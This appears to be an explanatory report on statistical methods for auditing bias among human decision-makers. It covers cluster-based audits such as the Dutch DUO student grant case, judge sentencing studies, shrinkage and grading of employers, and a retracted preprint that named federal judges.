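When the groups did not differ, the clusters still showed substantial differences in the data used to form them, but these disappeared in held-out people. When the groups did differ, the held-out data still showed it, though slightly less often. Splitting the 60 caseworkers' cases has the same effect in versions A and B.

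An audit with several clusters also runs several tests, one for each cluster against everyone else. If five independent tests each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. In the simulations, the false alarm rate was also far above 5%, even when the tests used held-out people. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with five clusters each p-value must be below 1%. This kept the false alarm rate at 5% or less but made real differences harder to detect. If an auditor made five comparisons like the even split in version B, the correction would lower the chance of detecting each difference from 56% to about 30%.

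Some measures cause false alarms even with held-out data and the correction. Holstege and colleagues simulated a yes-or-no outcome that was a coin flip for everyone, then fitted a logistic regression to predict it from the two characteristics. The regression picked up chance patterns, so its predictions varied with the characteristics. Because the clusters also depended on the characteristics, average predictions differed between clusters. This difference was often significant in a t-test on held-out people, because a new person with the same characteristics gets the same prediction. The false alarms largely went away when they compared the model's accuracy instead of its predictions.

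They recommend a permutation test for predictions. The auditor shuffles the outcomes among people, refits the model, recalculates the differences between clusters, and repeats this many times to see whether the real differences are unusually large. Whether this is the right test depends on whether the auditor cares about differences that would arise even if the characteristics predicted nothing.

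### Three clusters of students

For the audit, Holstege and colleagues started with the 248,649 students who received the grant in 2014. They excluded 34,050 whose risk DUO had recorded as unknown, for instance because it did not know how far away the parents lived. They used 80% of the remaining 214,599 for clustering and held out 20%. The method produced three clusters.

| Cluster | Students | Typical members | Rated high risk, all | Rated high risk, held-out | Non-European background (estimated) |
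|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University students living far from their parents | 3% | 3.4% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | Students in higher professional education | 19% | 18.9% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | Vocational students living nearer their parents | 50% | 49.5% | 41% |

Noise cannot explain the gap between 3% and 50%. If the auditors had assigned students at random to clusters of these sizes, the highest and lowest rates would typically have been about 0.3 percentage points apart.

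Each cluster's rate differed significantly from that of all other students in the held-out sample of 42,920. Even cluster 2 did, though its rate was only 2 points lower (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶). A test on that many students can detect very small differences. The difference for cluster 2 means little anyway, because its comparison group combines cluster 1, at 3%, with cluster 3, at 49%.

### Why the held-out gap was almost guaranteed

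Holstege and colleagues built the clusters from education, age and distance to parents, the same three characteristics that DUO used to calculate the risk score. Four types of education, five age bands and eight distance bands make 160 combinations. Students with the same combination always fall in the same cluster and, apart from the record adjustment, get the same score. Before that adjustment, half of the combinations are high risk. Nobody who lived more than 20 km from their parents could reach a score of 60, with or without the adjustment, which largely explains the low rate in cluster 1.

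The held-out students had the same combinations as the students used for clustering, and DUO had scored them with the same table, so a large gap among the first 80% was bound to reappear among the other 20%. The tiny p-values rule out only chance, which was never a plausible explanation.

This is circularity through construction, because the groups and the audited measure are calculated from the same inputs. Held-out cases remove circularity through noise but not this kind, since the relationship also holds in any new cases. The same is true when an office always routes incomplete applications to certain caseworkers.

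In the coin-flip simulation, too, the predictions and the clusters depended on the same characteristics. For DUO, Holstege and colleagues used an ordinary chi-square test, which compares the shares of students rated high risk. The permutation test they recommend for predictions needs true outcomes, and DUO had checked only 3,179 students. Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya's original method is also prone to this problem, because it clusters users by the recommender's own internal representation of them.

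Students in cluster 3 were about 15 times as likely as those in cluster 1 to be rated high risk, and that gap is real even though it was produced by construction. Clusters based on education and distance would have shown almost no gap if DUO had flagged students by the last digit of their student number. So if DUO had kept its rule secret, the clusters would have given auditors a useful clue about which characteristics mattered. But the auditors already had the scoring table, which shows exactly how each characteristic affects the score.

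The clusters also summarize that table only coarsely. About 40% of the held-out students rated high risk were in cluster 3, the worst cluster, while 55% were in cluster 2. An auditor who investigated only cluster 3 would have missed most of the students affected.

The clusters also depend on the settings. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report to the Dutch parliament by a foundation where several of the 2025 paper's authors work, applied the method to the same 214,599 students with a minimum cluster size of 25,000. It also found three clusters, with 3%, 21% and 53% rated high risk, but the one with the highest rate had 27,196 students instead of 35,042 and consisted entirely of higher vocational students. The cluster that an auditor would have examined first therefore contained no lower vocational students, even though they had the highest education factor.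 Algorithm Audit reports that being a lower vocational student correlated strongly with a non-European background.

Holstege and colleagues repeated the audit with 38,976 students from 2019, when most new university and professional students no longer qualified for the grant. They found two clusters, in which 17% and 46% of students were rated high risk. DUO was still scoring students on the same characteristics, so this gap was also almost certain in advance.

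### What the migration statistics add

The stronger evidence comes from data outside the clustering. Until 2024, investigators relied on students' last names and on estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). In May 2024, the national statistics office supplied counts of students by origin for each combination of education, age and distance. It counted students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent had been born outside Europe. Holstege and colleagues used the counts to estimate the share of such students in each cluster. Because each combination belongs to a single cluster, the main error in these estimates comes from the office rounding the counts to the nearest ten and withholding very small groups.

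Neither the scoring rule nor the clustering used migration background, so the method did not force the shares to rise from 10% to 41%. Age alone would have produced the opposite disparity, because DUO gave younger students more points and older students were more likely to have a non-European background. Algorithm Audit attributes the disparity to education and distance. The pattern was similar in 2019, with an estimated 14% in the lower-risk cluster and 36% in the higher-risk one.

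The audit is therefore good evidence that DUO's rule disadvantaged students with a non-European background, but weaker evidence that clustering would have uncovered this without the statistics. Holstege and colleagues chose the high-risk rating as their bias measure partly because they already knew it had contributed to discrimination. An auditor without that knowledge would have had three clusters of students who differed in education and distance, and would have needed to guess which demographic groups they represented.

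The three clusters also understate the disparity, probably by a good deal. If background made no difference to the ratings within a cluster, the cluster figures would imply that DUO rated about 28% of students with a non-European background high risk, compared with 18% of everyone else, a ratio of about 1.5. Algorithm Audit counted the ratings directly and found a ratio of 2.0 between students with a non-European background and those of Dutch origin, a slightly different comparison group.

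The match between risk ratings and background also depends on which students were analyzed. Students with a non-European background made up 22% of all grant recipients in 2014, and the published figures imply that they made up roughly 40% of the 34,050 students left out. Excluding the 34,050 was reasonable because the rule made no prediction for them. But their risk score was zero and their non-European share was about as large as cluster 3's, so the match would have looked weaker if the auditors had included them as a fourth group.

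Holstege and colleagues published a later version in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, with the same audit figures but a different description of the bias measure. The measure was first whether DUO rated a student high risk. It now requires equal chances of a high-risk rating for students with and without a non-European background. The clustering still had no data on background, so in practice it used the rating as before. Clusters can have equal rates while demographic groups within them do not, and this can be detected only with the outside statistics. Holstege and colleagues now also say that the comparison with those statistics validates the clustering method but does not replace an audit based on demographic data, which seems right.

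Algorithm Audit also counted directly which students staff selected for checks after DUO's scoring rule had rated them. Among students rated high risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. The clustering could not have shown this, because it compared only the ratings. Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudice among individual officials was the cause. The working instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student houses from home visits, but the investigation did not cover how the difference arose.

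These figures don't show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO checked them more, so it caught more of them, and Algorithm Audit considered the available random sample too small to settle the question. Under EU law, a rule that disadvantages one group can still be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Holstege and colleagues therefore treat a high-rate cluster as a reason for experts to investigate, and say that clustering alone cannot establish unlawful discrimination.

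## What else could decision-makers be grouped by?

The best evidence in the Dutch case came from migration statistics, which had played no part in the scoring or the clustering. An auditor of judges or caseworkers can also look for information that does not come from the audited outcomes, such as the decision-makers' training or their answers to a shared set of cases. The auditor can also look at which cases a person approves instead of how many, or avoid grouping decision-makers.

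### Attributes fixed beforehand

Suppose 30 of the 60 caseworkers trained under an old manual and 30 under a new one. Luck with last year's applications cannot change which manual a caseworker trained under. In version A, the expected gap between the two groups is therefore zero, and an ordinary test raises a false alarm in about 5% of audits. The auditor can compare the groups using all 6,000 cases, without holding any out.

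However, the manual may be only weakly related to how caseworkers decide. If it explained 4% of the variance in true rates in version B, the gap would be only 2 points, compared with 8 under perfect sorting, and a test on the 60 rates would detect it in about one audit in five. The manual would also be a poor predictor for individuals, since a random caseworker from the more lenient half would have a lower true rate than a random one from the other half 39% of the time. In Cook County, too, judges' attributes predicted little of the variation that Abrams and colleagues found.

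*Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang, 2018) groups US federal judges by the party of the president who appointed them. The data cover 546,916 defendants sentenced between 1999 and 2015 by 1,398 judges, of whom 710 were Republican appointees and 688 were Democratic appointees. Federal courts generally assign cases at random, and balance checks showed no sign that the two groups of judges received different kinds of defendants.

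Their regression gives each judge a separate baseline, so a judge who is harsh on everyone does not count as biased. It also adjusts for the type of crime, criminal history, age, education, citizenship and several other characteristics. This leaves each judge's group gap, the extra time that Black defendants receive compared with similar non-Black defendants. The gap was 3.0 months wider among Republican appointees than among Democratic appointees. Republican appointees also gave women sentences 2.0 months shorter, relative to men, than Democratic appointees did.

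The size of the racial difference depends on the controls. Federal guidelines give each offence a severity level, which depends partly on facts the judge finds. Adjusting for that level reduces the difference from 3.0 months to 1.6. Cohen and Yang prefer the larger figure because Black defendants before Republican appointees also received slightly higher severity levels, so the adjustment could hide some of the judges' influence. Adjusting for mandatory minimum sentences, which depend largely on prosecutors, also halves the estimate. The result held when they let the racial gap vary by court, so it does not only reflect where Republican appointees sit.

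The comparison also depends on whether sentence differences are measured in months or percentages. In a version of the analysis without separate baselines, Republican appointees gave non-Black defendants 2.4 months more than Democratic appointees did, and Black defendants 5.1 months more. But Black defendants had longer sentences on average, 79 months compared with 52 for non-Black defendants. If Republican appointees had lengthened every sentence by the same percentage, the racial gap would still have widened by about 1.2 months, nearly half of the 2.7-month difference.

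The sample is also unusual. Cohen and Yang had to match records that named the judge with records that gave the defendant's race, using details such as the court, the month and the sentence. They matched about half of the cases, and these had an average sentence of 59 months, compared with 47 in the full data. Since the sentence was one of the matching fields, the outcome helped determine which cases entered the study. This would distort the main result only if it affected Black defendants differently under the two groups of judges, which is possible but not obviously likely.

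An auditor who tries many attributes and reports the one with the widest gap is still using the outcomes to choose the groups. Cohen and Yang also examined judges' race, sex, experience and past work as prosecutors, and a measure of racial prejudice in the state. They tested whether each was related to the racial gap and the sex gap, and whether those relationships differed by party. That makes at least 20 comparisons, so at least one significant result would be likely even if none of the attributes mattered. They found several, including narrower racial gaps among female judges and among more experienced judges. Chance probably doesn't explain them all, but each is less certain than the result for party, which Cohen and Yang set out to test.

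The relevant attribute may belong to the court rather than the judge. In *Can Racial Diversity among Judges Affect Sentencing Outcomes?*, Harris (2024) analysed about 431,000 felony cases involving 89 judges in Cook County from 1995 to 2013. As the share of Black judges in the Chicago courthouse rose, white judges became less likely to incarcerate Black defendants, which narrowed the incarceration gap between Black and white defendants by up to 7 percentage points. A judge's own race was unrelated to the racial gap in that judge's decisions, although Black judges incarcerated defendants about 5 percentage points less often overall. According to Harris, earlier studies disagree about whether Black judges are more lenient, harsher or no different.

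Chicago assigns cases to judges at random, but the make-up of the court was not random. Harris's main measure has only one value per year for 19 years, so anything else that changed over those years could be partly responsible, even after adjusting for a time trend. Harris found no significant relationship in two suburban courthouses, whose judges rarely saw their Black colleagues in Chicago, and treats this as support for the explanation. But the suburban estimates are too imprecise to rule out the relationship found in Chicago.

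Auditors can group employers by industry, as they can group decision-makers by party or training. Each comparison measures an average difference between groups, so it is not grounds for calling any particular member biased.

### Decisions on the same cases

An auditor can give all the caseworkers the same model files, known as vignettes. Much of the noise in version A comes from which applications each caseworker happens to receive, and shared files remove that part. The rest comes from inconsistency, because people would decide the same file differently on another day. A median split on 100 shared files would create a gap of about 5 points instead of 8 if any two of the identical caseworkers would agree on 80% of files, and no gap if they always agreed.

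The auditor can group caseworkers by their vignette decisions and compare the groups on real applications, which serve as held-out cases. But having each caseworker review 100 files adds 6,000 decisions, and caseworkers may decide differently when they know nobody's benefit depends on the answer.

*Differential Parity* (Yu, Xi and Shetty, 2026) proposes a test for cases that two people have both scored. The auditor subtracts one person's score from the other's for each case and checks whether the difference is related to a characteristic such as sex. There is relative bias if one rater scores only women a point higher than the other does, but not if that rater scores everybody a point higher. A finding of relative bias requires a p-value below 0.05 and a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations. The test does not show which rater is fair, and it cannot detect a bias that both share.

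They tried it on 5,500 photographs of faces that 60 people had rated for attractiveness. This is one of the few public datasets in which many people judged the same cases. They compared three of the raters with each other and with the average of all 60. Relative to the others, one rater favoured women over men by 0.44 to 0.49 standard deviations.

In most offices, only one person decides each application. To imitate this, Yu and colleagues split the photographs at random and used each rater's scores for only one half. A model then served as a bridge:

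1. Train a model on the first rater's scores for the first half.
2. Calculate the model's average error against the first rater, separately for men and women.
3. Calculate the same errors against the second rater on the other half.
4. Subtract one set of errors from the other. If the model scores all women too low, this affects both sets and cancels out.

Over 20 random splits, the bridge missed 7.5% of the relative biases found in the full data. The reported false-alarm rate is 9.5%, although the paper's results for individual pairs average about 4%. Comparing the raters' group averages missed 64% of the biases, but both methods estimate the same difference, and most of the gap in their miss rates comes from the 0.2 threshold. Individual ratings vary more than the differences between two ratings of the same photograph, so the same bias amounts to fewer standard deviations when averages are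 compared and is less likely to reach the threshold. In the one split that the paper reports in detail, the comparison of averages was statistically significant for every relative bias it was counted as missing.

The bridge also requires comparable cases. A random split provides them, but cases may differ between caseworkers if an office sends incomplete applications to certain ones. The model's errors in step 2 are also on the same photographs used to train it. These errors tend to be smaller than errors on new photographs, so the cancellation may be incomplete.

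A second test used ratings of 148 PhD applicants in 2022 and 174 in 2023. In both years, one member of the admissions committee rated applicants with US degrees about half a standard deviation lower, relative to the committee's consensus. Because the applicants were different in the second year, this is better evidence of a stable preference than a large difference in either year alone. Yu and colleagues treat the consensus as a fair reference, although the committee could have agreed on an unfair standard.

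An earlier approach trained a model on one person's decisions and tested the model for bias. Yu and Xi (2021), in *A Pilot Study on Detecting Unfairness in Human Decisions With Machine*, evaluated this method by adding artificial bias to five datasets. It detected the bias in all five only when they had altered at least 30% of the relevant labels. They called the method unsuitable for real-world use.

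In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a separate model for each of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates decided whether to grant defendants a personal bond, which lets them go without paying cash bail, and granted it in 17.5% of 22,361 cases. Each model was a small decision tree, which predicts a decision from a short series of questions about factors such as age, warrants and charges. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree matched at least 85% of decisions. In pairs of similar cases, the same magistrate made the same decision 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues conclude that most magistrates follow simple rules, and that these rules differ between magistrates.

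These results partly reflect how the researchers selected the cases. They first removed about 18% of the cases because none of a magistrate's best trees could predict the decision. They examined the records of 100 of these and traced every one to a form error or to information missing from the data. These problems explain why the trees failed, but removing the failures guarantees a better fit. If a tree correctly predicts 78 of 100 decisions and the auditor removes 18 of its errors, its accuracy rises from 78% to 78/82, or 95%. Before the removal, the best tree reached 85% accuracy for only four of the 21 magistrates. The removal probably also raised the 76% figure, because it took out decisions that broke a magistrate's usual pattern.

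Manchanda and colleagues then applied each magistrate's trees to other magistrates' cases, where the trees usually made more errors. One magistrate's trees were wrong in about 6% of that magistrate's own cases and much more often in those of two colleagues. But each magistrate's trees had an advantage on that magistrate's cases because they were built from them. Suppose an auditor builds a tree for each caseworker in version A. Each tree sorts the 100 applications into ten sets of ten, using details unrelated to approval, and predicts the caseworker's majority decision in each set. It will match about 62% of its own caseworker's decisions and 50% of anyone else's, so the 60 identical caseworkers will seem to follow 60 different rules. The advantage disappears when the trees are tested on cases that weren't used to build them.

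The 55% agreement between magistrates is also hard to interpret. Manchanda and colleagues treat 50% as the agreement rate expected from random guessing, but two magistrates who each granted bonds to a random 17.5% of defendants would agree 71% of the time. The right benchmark depends on the mix of outcomes in the matched cases. Magistrates who differed only in how often they granted bonds would also agree with themselves more than with each other.

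Models of two magistrates predict different decisions in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. No defendant went before both magistrates, and the figure comes from a search that could return up to 150 rules for each of 420 ordered pairs of magistrates. A predicted disagreement is therefore best used as a hypothesis. The auditor can test it by comparing how often the two magistrates release young defendants in later cases, if the court assigns those cases at random.

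### The pattern of decisions

Auerbach and Sobel warned that judges with equal outcome rates may decide the same cases differently. Sithole (2026), in *Multi-Margin Selection in Leniency Designs*, illustrates this with three judges and two equally common types of defendant. If released, 15% of the first type and 35% of the second commit misconduct.

| Judge | First type released | Second type released | All released | Misconduct among those released |
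|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 55% | 20.5% |
| B | 55% | 45% | 50% | 24% |
| C | 30% | 70% | 50% | 29% |

Clustering by release rate would put B and C together, although C is much stricter with the first type of defendant and more lenient with the second. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang's subtraction for isolating marginal defendants also fails for judges like A and C. Of every 100 defendants, A releases five more than C, but 3.25 fewer of the defendants A releases commit misconduct. The subtraction would therefore give the five marginal defendants a misconduct risk of −65%.

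Sithole looked for such patterns in 94,210 felony bail decisions in Miami-Dade County. If judges differ along a single scale of leniency, comparing any two points on that scale should give roughly the same estimate of how release affects time in prison. The estimates differed significantly for Black defendants (p = 0.005) but not for others (p = 0.33). A second test, for judges who are more lenient in some kinds of case and stricter in others, gave a similar split (p = 0.025 and 0.22). A significant result in one group but not the other is only weak evidence that the groups differ.

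Sithole also estimates that nearly all of the racial difference in the effect of release comes from the kinds of cases on which judges disagree. But the estimate for this component is −0.22 with a standard error of 1.8, so it is very weak evidence, and Sithole calls it directional only.

The Miami analysis still groups judges by outcomes, placing them in ten bins by their release rates in other cases. It can therefore detect opposing patterns between levels of leniency, but it would miss differences between judges with the same overall rate, such as B and C, who would fall in the same bin.

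To separate B from C, an auditor would have to calculate a rate for each type of case and cluster on those rates. These rates are noisier because each is based on fewer cases. If each caseworker in version A has 50 applications of each of two kinds, the difference between a caseworker's two approval rates has a standard deviation of 10 points from noise alone. If the auditor then splits the office at the median difference, half of the caseworkers will seem to favour the first kind by 8 points on average, and the other half will seem to favour the second kind by the same amount. With five kinds of 20 cases each, the standard deviation of each rate would be about 11 points. The auditor should therefore choose a few kinds of case in advance, form the clusters on one part of the data and compare them on held-out cases.

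### No groups

A multilevel model estimates how widely the true rates vary without sorting anyone. The random-effects models in GAO's asylum audit were of this type. For approvals and rejections, the usual form is

log-odds of approval = a + b × case characteristics + u

Here a sets the overall level, b adjusts for the case, and u is the decision-maker's departure from the average. Under the model, the values of u follow a bell curve centred on zero. Fitting the model to all the cases at once gives an estimate of that curve's standard deviation. Converted to percentage points, the estimate would usually be close to zero in version A and about 5 in version B. With only sixty caseworkers, the estimate would be imprecise, and a typical 95% interval in version B would run from about 3 to 7 points.

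The auditor can report the result as an applicant's chance of approval. In version B, that chance is about 44% with a caseworker at the 10th percentile of leniency and 56% with one at the 90th.

The model can also include the other kinds of information. If the training manual accounts for a gap of 2 points, adding it lowers the remaining standard deviation only from 5.0 to 4.9, so it explains little of the variation. Adding a second departure for women to each decision-maker lets the model measure the spread in group gaps. Adding one for each kind of case would allow for judges like B and C. In Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's study of bail, which Sithole describes as a hierarchical model, judges could also differ in how precisely they assessed risk.

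The auditor gives up a list of names or categories, and a manager cannot tell from a standard deviation whom to retrain. The model does produce an estimate for each person, already moved towards the average, but publishing those estimates brings back the problem of labelling people on noisy evidence. Like the corrected variance, the estimated spread still includes unrecorded differences in caseload mix.

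Two offices can also have the same standard deviation but different patterns of variation. The standard deviation would be 5 points in version B, where everyone differs a little, and also in an office where 57 caseworkers are identical and three approve 23 points less often. The first office might need clearer rules for everyone, while the second should review the three caseworkers' files. The auditor should therefore plot the individual rates as well. With 100 cases per caseworker, those three would stand out because 23 points is more than four times the sampling noise.

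## Can decision-makers be graded on outcomes without misleading readers?

Managers and regulators sometimes need to single out particular decision-makers to retrain or investigate, and the outcomes are often the only evidence about them.

Averages can also hide discrimination by individual companies. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, sent fictitious job applications to large US companies and found almost no average difference in how often employers contacted men and women. But the gap between men and women varied across companies nearly three times as much as the gap between Black and white applicants. The researchers graded four companies as strongly preferring men and four as strongly preferring women.

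They also argue that enforcement is slow, and that customers and employees may put pressure on a company before a regulator does. Readers tend to treat any published list of estimates as a ranking, despite any caveats in the footnotes. If people are going to rank decision-makers anyway, the auditor might as well work out which rankings the data support.

### Shrinking one caseworker's rate

Suppose a caseworker in version B approved 60 of 100 applications. The office average is 50% and the reliability is 0.5, so the best estimate of the caseworker's true rate is

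50 + 0.5 × (60 − 50) = 55%

This adjustment is called shrinkage. The adjusted estimate is still uncertain, because the true approval rates of caseworkers with 60 approvals have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. A 95% interval runs from 48% to 62%, and about 8% of these caseworkers are actually stricter than average.

The calculation needs a prior, which is the distribution of true rates the auditor expects before looking at this caseworker's decisions. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from all the decision-makers together. In version B, the auditor would use the 60 observed rates to estimate the prior's average (50%) and, after correcting for noise, its standard deviation (5 points).

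Kline and colleagues set out three assumptions behind the basic method: the noise in each estimate follows a bell curve of known width, the noise is independent across decision-makers, and the true values all come from one distribution that does not depend on how noisy each estimate is. The third assumption fails easily. If new recruits have few cases and really are stricter, the method will pull their estimates furthest towards the office average and make them look more lenient than they are.

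Shrinkage also understates how unusual the most unusual caseworkers are. A caseworker whose true rate is 60% will receive an estimate of 55% on average, even though the estimates are right on average across caseworkers with the same record. When everyone has the same number of cases, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so it can't move anyone out of the wrong cluster.

### When to rank two decision-makers

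Kline and colleagues form grades by comparing decision-makers in pairs. Suppose the probability that A is more biased than B, given the data, is π. An auditor who ranks the pair correctly gains λ, one who ranks it wrongly loses 1, and one who declares a tie gets 0. Grading A as worse has an expected payoff of

λπ − (1 − π)

which is positive only if π is greater than 1/(1 + λ). The researchers chose λ = 0.25, so they need a probability above 80%.

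One justification for that figure is based on what readers already know. Suppose 60% of them know which of two companies is less biased, and the rest guess. If the auditor reports a tie, 80% of readers choose correctly: the informed 60% and half of the others. If the auditor ranks the companies, everyone follows the ranking, so it does better than a tie only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If no readers knew which company was less biased, any ranking more than 50% likely to be right would help.

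This argument is based only on the readers' choices and leaves out the harm to someone wrongly graded as worse. That harm matters more for a named caseworker than for a large company. In version B, the 80% threshold treats two caseworkers as tied unless they are at least 9 approvals apart, which leaves about 60% of pairs tied. A 90% threshold would require a gap of at least 13 approvals and leave about 80% of pairs tied.

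Applying the threshold pair by pair can produce contradictions. For three caseworkers in version B with 44, 50 and 56 approvals, the auditor can be 88% sure that the first is stricter than the third, but only 73% sure which is stricter in each of the other two pairs. The rule therefore requires the second to share a grade with both the first and the third, while the first and third get different grades, which is impossible. Kline and colleagues solve this by choosing all the grades at once to maximize the total expected payoff over all pairs. Giving two caseworkers different grades then usually requires more than 80% certainty.

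### Grades for 97 employers

The experiment covered 108 companies from the Fortune 500. Between October 2019 and April 2021, the researchers sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different US county, and tried to send each vacancy four pairs of applications. In each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively white name to one application and a distinctively Black name to the other. They sent about 84,000 applications to 11,000 jobs. The outcome was whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days. Because the names were assigned at random, differences between applicants can't explain a company's racial gap the way differences between cases might explain a judge's.

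The researchers graded 97 of the companies, leaving out those that contacted fewer than 3% of applicants or had fewer than 40 sampled jobs. They measured each gap as the difference between the logarithms of the contact rates, which is roughly the percentage by which a company favoured white applicants. A gap in percentage points would have made companies that contact few people look fairer.

The average gap was about 10%. The standard error for a single company also averaged about 10%, while the true gaps had a standard deviation of only about 7%. The reliability of a typical estimate was therefore about 0.3, lower than in version B, even with hundreds of applications per company.

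The third assumption failed here too, because companies with more precise estimates tended to show less bias. Kline and colleagues modelled this relationship and in effect shrank each estimate towards those of companies with similar standard errors. When they tried the standard formula, which shrinks every estimate towards one overall average, the ranking was worse than one based on the raw estimates.

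They produced the two sets of grades in the table, one from each company's own results and another that also used its industry. The share of pairs ranked and the error rate among those pairs follow from the number of companies in each grade.

| | Without industry | With industry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grades | 3 | 4 |
| Companies in the worst grade | 2 | 9 |
| Companies in the best grade | 14 | 11 |
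| Estimated racial gap, worst grade | 24% | 23% |
| Estimated racial gap, best grade | 3% | 3% |
| Variation between companies explained | 25% | 70% |
| Pairs with different grades | 28% | 57% |
| Misranked, out of all pairs | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Misranked, out of pairs with different grades | 14% | 10% |

The 3.9% is easy to misread because it is a share of all pairs, including the 72% that are tied and can't be misranked. Among the pairs that the first set of grades does rank, about one in seven is in the wrong order. Most of these errors involve neighbouring grades, and the expected error rate between the worst and best grades is under 1%. Ranking all 97 companies individually would have misranked 27% of pairs.

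By the same arithmetic, the second set, which adds industry, gets a smaller share of its ranked pairs wrong than the first. Its headline error rate is higher, 5.6% against 3.9%, but it ranks twice as many pairs.

Knowing a company's industry helps estimate its gap because companies in the same industry behave alike. The estimated gap was 22% among car dealers, repairers and parts sellers, and about 5% among food stores. When a company's own estimate is noisy, the model gives more weight to its industry's average.

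A company's grade can change when the model takes its industry into account. The applications sent to Disney showed a preference of about 12% for Black applicants, but with a standard error of 24%, this estimate is too imprecise to show which group Disney favored, if either. Disney received the middle grade without industry and the worst grade with it, because the sampled jobs were mostly in its shops and the other companies in that retail category had large gaps. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that using industry improves accuracy on average but can worsen it for unusual companies. A reader who sees the worst grade beside a company's name will assume that it reflects the company's own conduct. Grades that ignore industry therefore seem fairer for a public list, while a regulator choosing where to investigate first has good reason to use grades that include it.

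### Does the grading create the gap?

Kline and colleagues used the same applications to form the grades and to estimate the gaps of 24% and 3%, but they averaged the shrunken estimates in each grade. Averaging the raw estimates would have been double dipping, because the luck that put a company in the worst grade would also have inflated its gap. In version B, averaging the shrunken rates in each half gives the real gap of 5.6 points rather than the observed 11.3. In version A, the estimated reliability would usually be close to zero. Hardly any pair would then reach 80%, so the auditor would usually give all 60 caseworkers the same grade and have no gap to report.

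The researchers also tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They graded the experiment's 76 first names by how often employers contacted applicants with each name, without using information about which names were distinctively Black or white. The method produced two grades. Of the 23 names in the lower grade, 20 were distinctively Black, and of the 53 in the higher grade, 35 were distinctively white. So grades based only on outcomes can recover a real division, though 18 Black names ended up in the higher grade.

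The size of the gap between the company grades still depends on the model. Only two companies are in the worst grade, at the end of the distribution where there are the fewest companies from which to estimate its shape. The model also assumes that no company is biased against white applicants. The raw estimates showed such a bias at 21 of the 97 companies, but a test found this consistent with chance (p = 0.94), so the assumption is reasonable. However, it forces every company's estimated gap above zero, so the 3% gap estimated for the best grade is not evidence that those companies discriminate.

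Other choices also affect the grades. In an earlier draft, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) reported four grades that misranked 5% of pairs and explained nearly half of the variation. With different industry categories, fewer companies received the worst grade. Researchers could check the 24% figure with fewer assumptions by forming the grades on some of the experiment's five waves and measuring the gaps on the others.

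Grades also show only how companies rank against one another. If all 97 companies discriminated heavily but to different degrees, some would still get the best grade. Kline and colleagues print each company's estimated gap and a 95% interval beside its grade so readers can see how large the bias might be.

### Bail judges in New York

Auditors can't randomly assign race to real defendants, so if a judge releases 90% of white defendants and 80% of Black defendants, part of the difference may reflect differences in misconduct risk, which auditors can't observe for those detained. To address this, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges in New York City to estimate the average misconduct risk for each race.

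Suppose, for example, that some judges release 60% of Black defendants, and 20% of those released commit misconduct. Other judges release 80%, and 25% of those released commit misconduct. Because the judges receive comparable defendants, the auditor can extend the line through these two points to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, and infer an average risk of 30% for Black defendants. Suppose the same method gives 20% for white defendants. The auditor can then work out whom a particular judge releases.

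| Out of 100 defendants of each race | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 20 | 30 |
| Released by this judge | 90 | 80 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 15 | 20 |
| Release rate for those who would commit misconduct | 75% | 67% |
| Release rate for those who would not | 94% | 86% |

This judge releases white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants who would behave the same way, whatever that behavior would be. Risk therefore explains only about 2 points of the 10-point gap in release rates.

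In New York, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attribute about two-thirds of the average racial difference in release rates to judges releasing equally risky defendants of different races at different rates, and the rest to differences in risk. They call the first part disparate impact, whatever its source, so it would include the effect of a judge who never considers race but gives heavy weight to something correlated with it. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, which means using race to predict risk.

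The weakest step is extending the line beyond the most lenient judges. If the relationship curves there, the estimate of average risk will be wrong, which will make every judge's figure wrong too.

Judges also differed significantly from one another. According to a summary of *Measuring racial discrimination in bail decisions*, 87% of them released white defendants at a higher rate than equally risky Black defendants. That figure describes the judges as a group, and an auditor could not identify the other 13% by listing every judge whose measured gap in release rates was zero or negative. If every judge had a true gap of 5 points, measured with noise of 5 points, about 16% of them would appear on that list by chance.

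### Naming federal judges

In July 2021, Christian Michael Smith, Nicholas Goldrosen and colleagues released a preprint, *The Most Discriminatory Federal Judges*, which compared the sentences each judge gave to defendants of different races whose recorded characteristics were similar. It named the judges with what the researchers considered the clearest evidence of discrimination, and reported that several of them gave Black and Hispanic defendants sentences twice as long as those of similar white defendants.

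The press accepted the list without question. Filter's *Bombshell Paper Names the Federal Judges Guilty of the Most Racist Sentencing* named four judges and suggested that all of them could resign. In a public statement in August 2021, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania objected that the claims about two judges there contradicted its long experience of appearing before them. That experience is weak evidence either way, since lawyers in a courtroom would struggle to notice a percentage gap spread over hundreds of different cases.

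The statistical criticism was more damaging. The law professor Jonah Gelbach publicly challenged the analysis, and within weeks the researchers had removed the judges' names, changed the title and asked people not to rely on the earlier version. *Authors of provocative paper retract judge-specific claims about "most discriminatory" federal sentencing judges* (2021) quotes Smith's explanation that the team now thought it more likely than it had before that an "actually unproblematic" judge could appear at the extreme because of chance, missing data or hidden factors in the cases.

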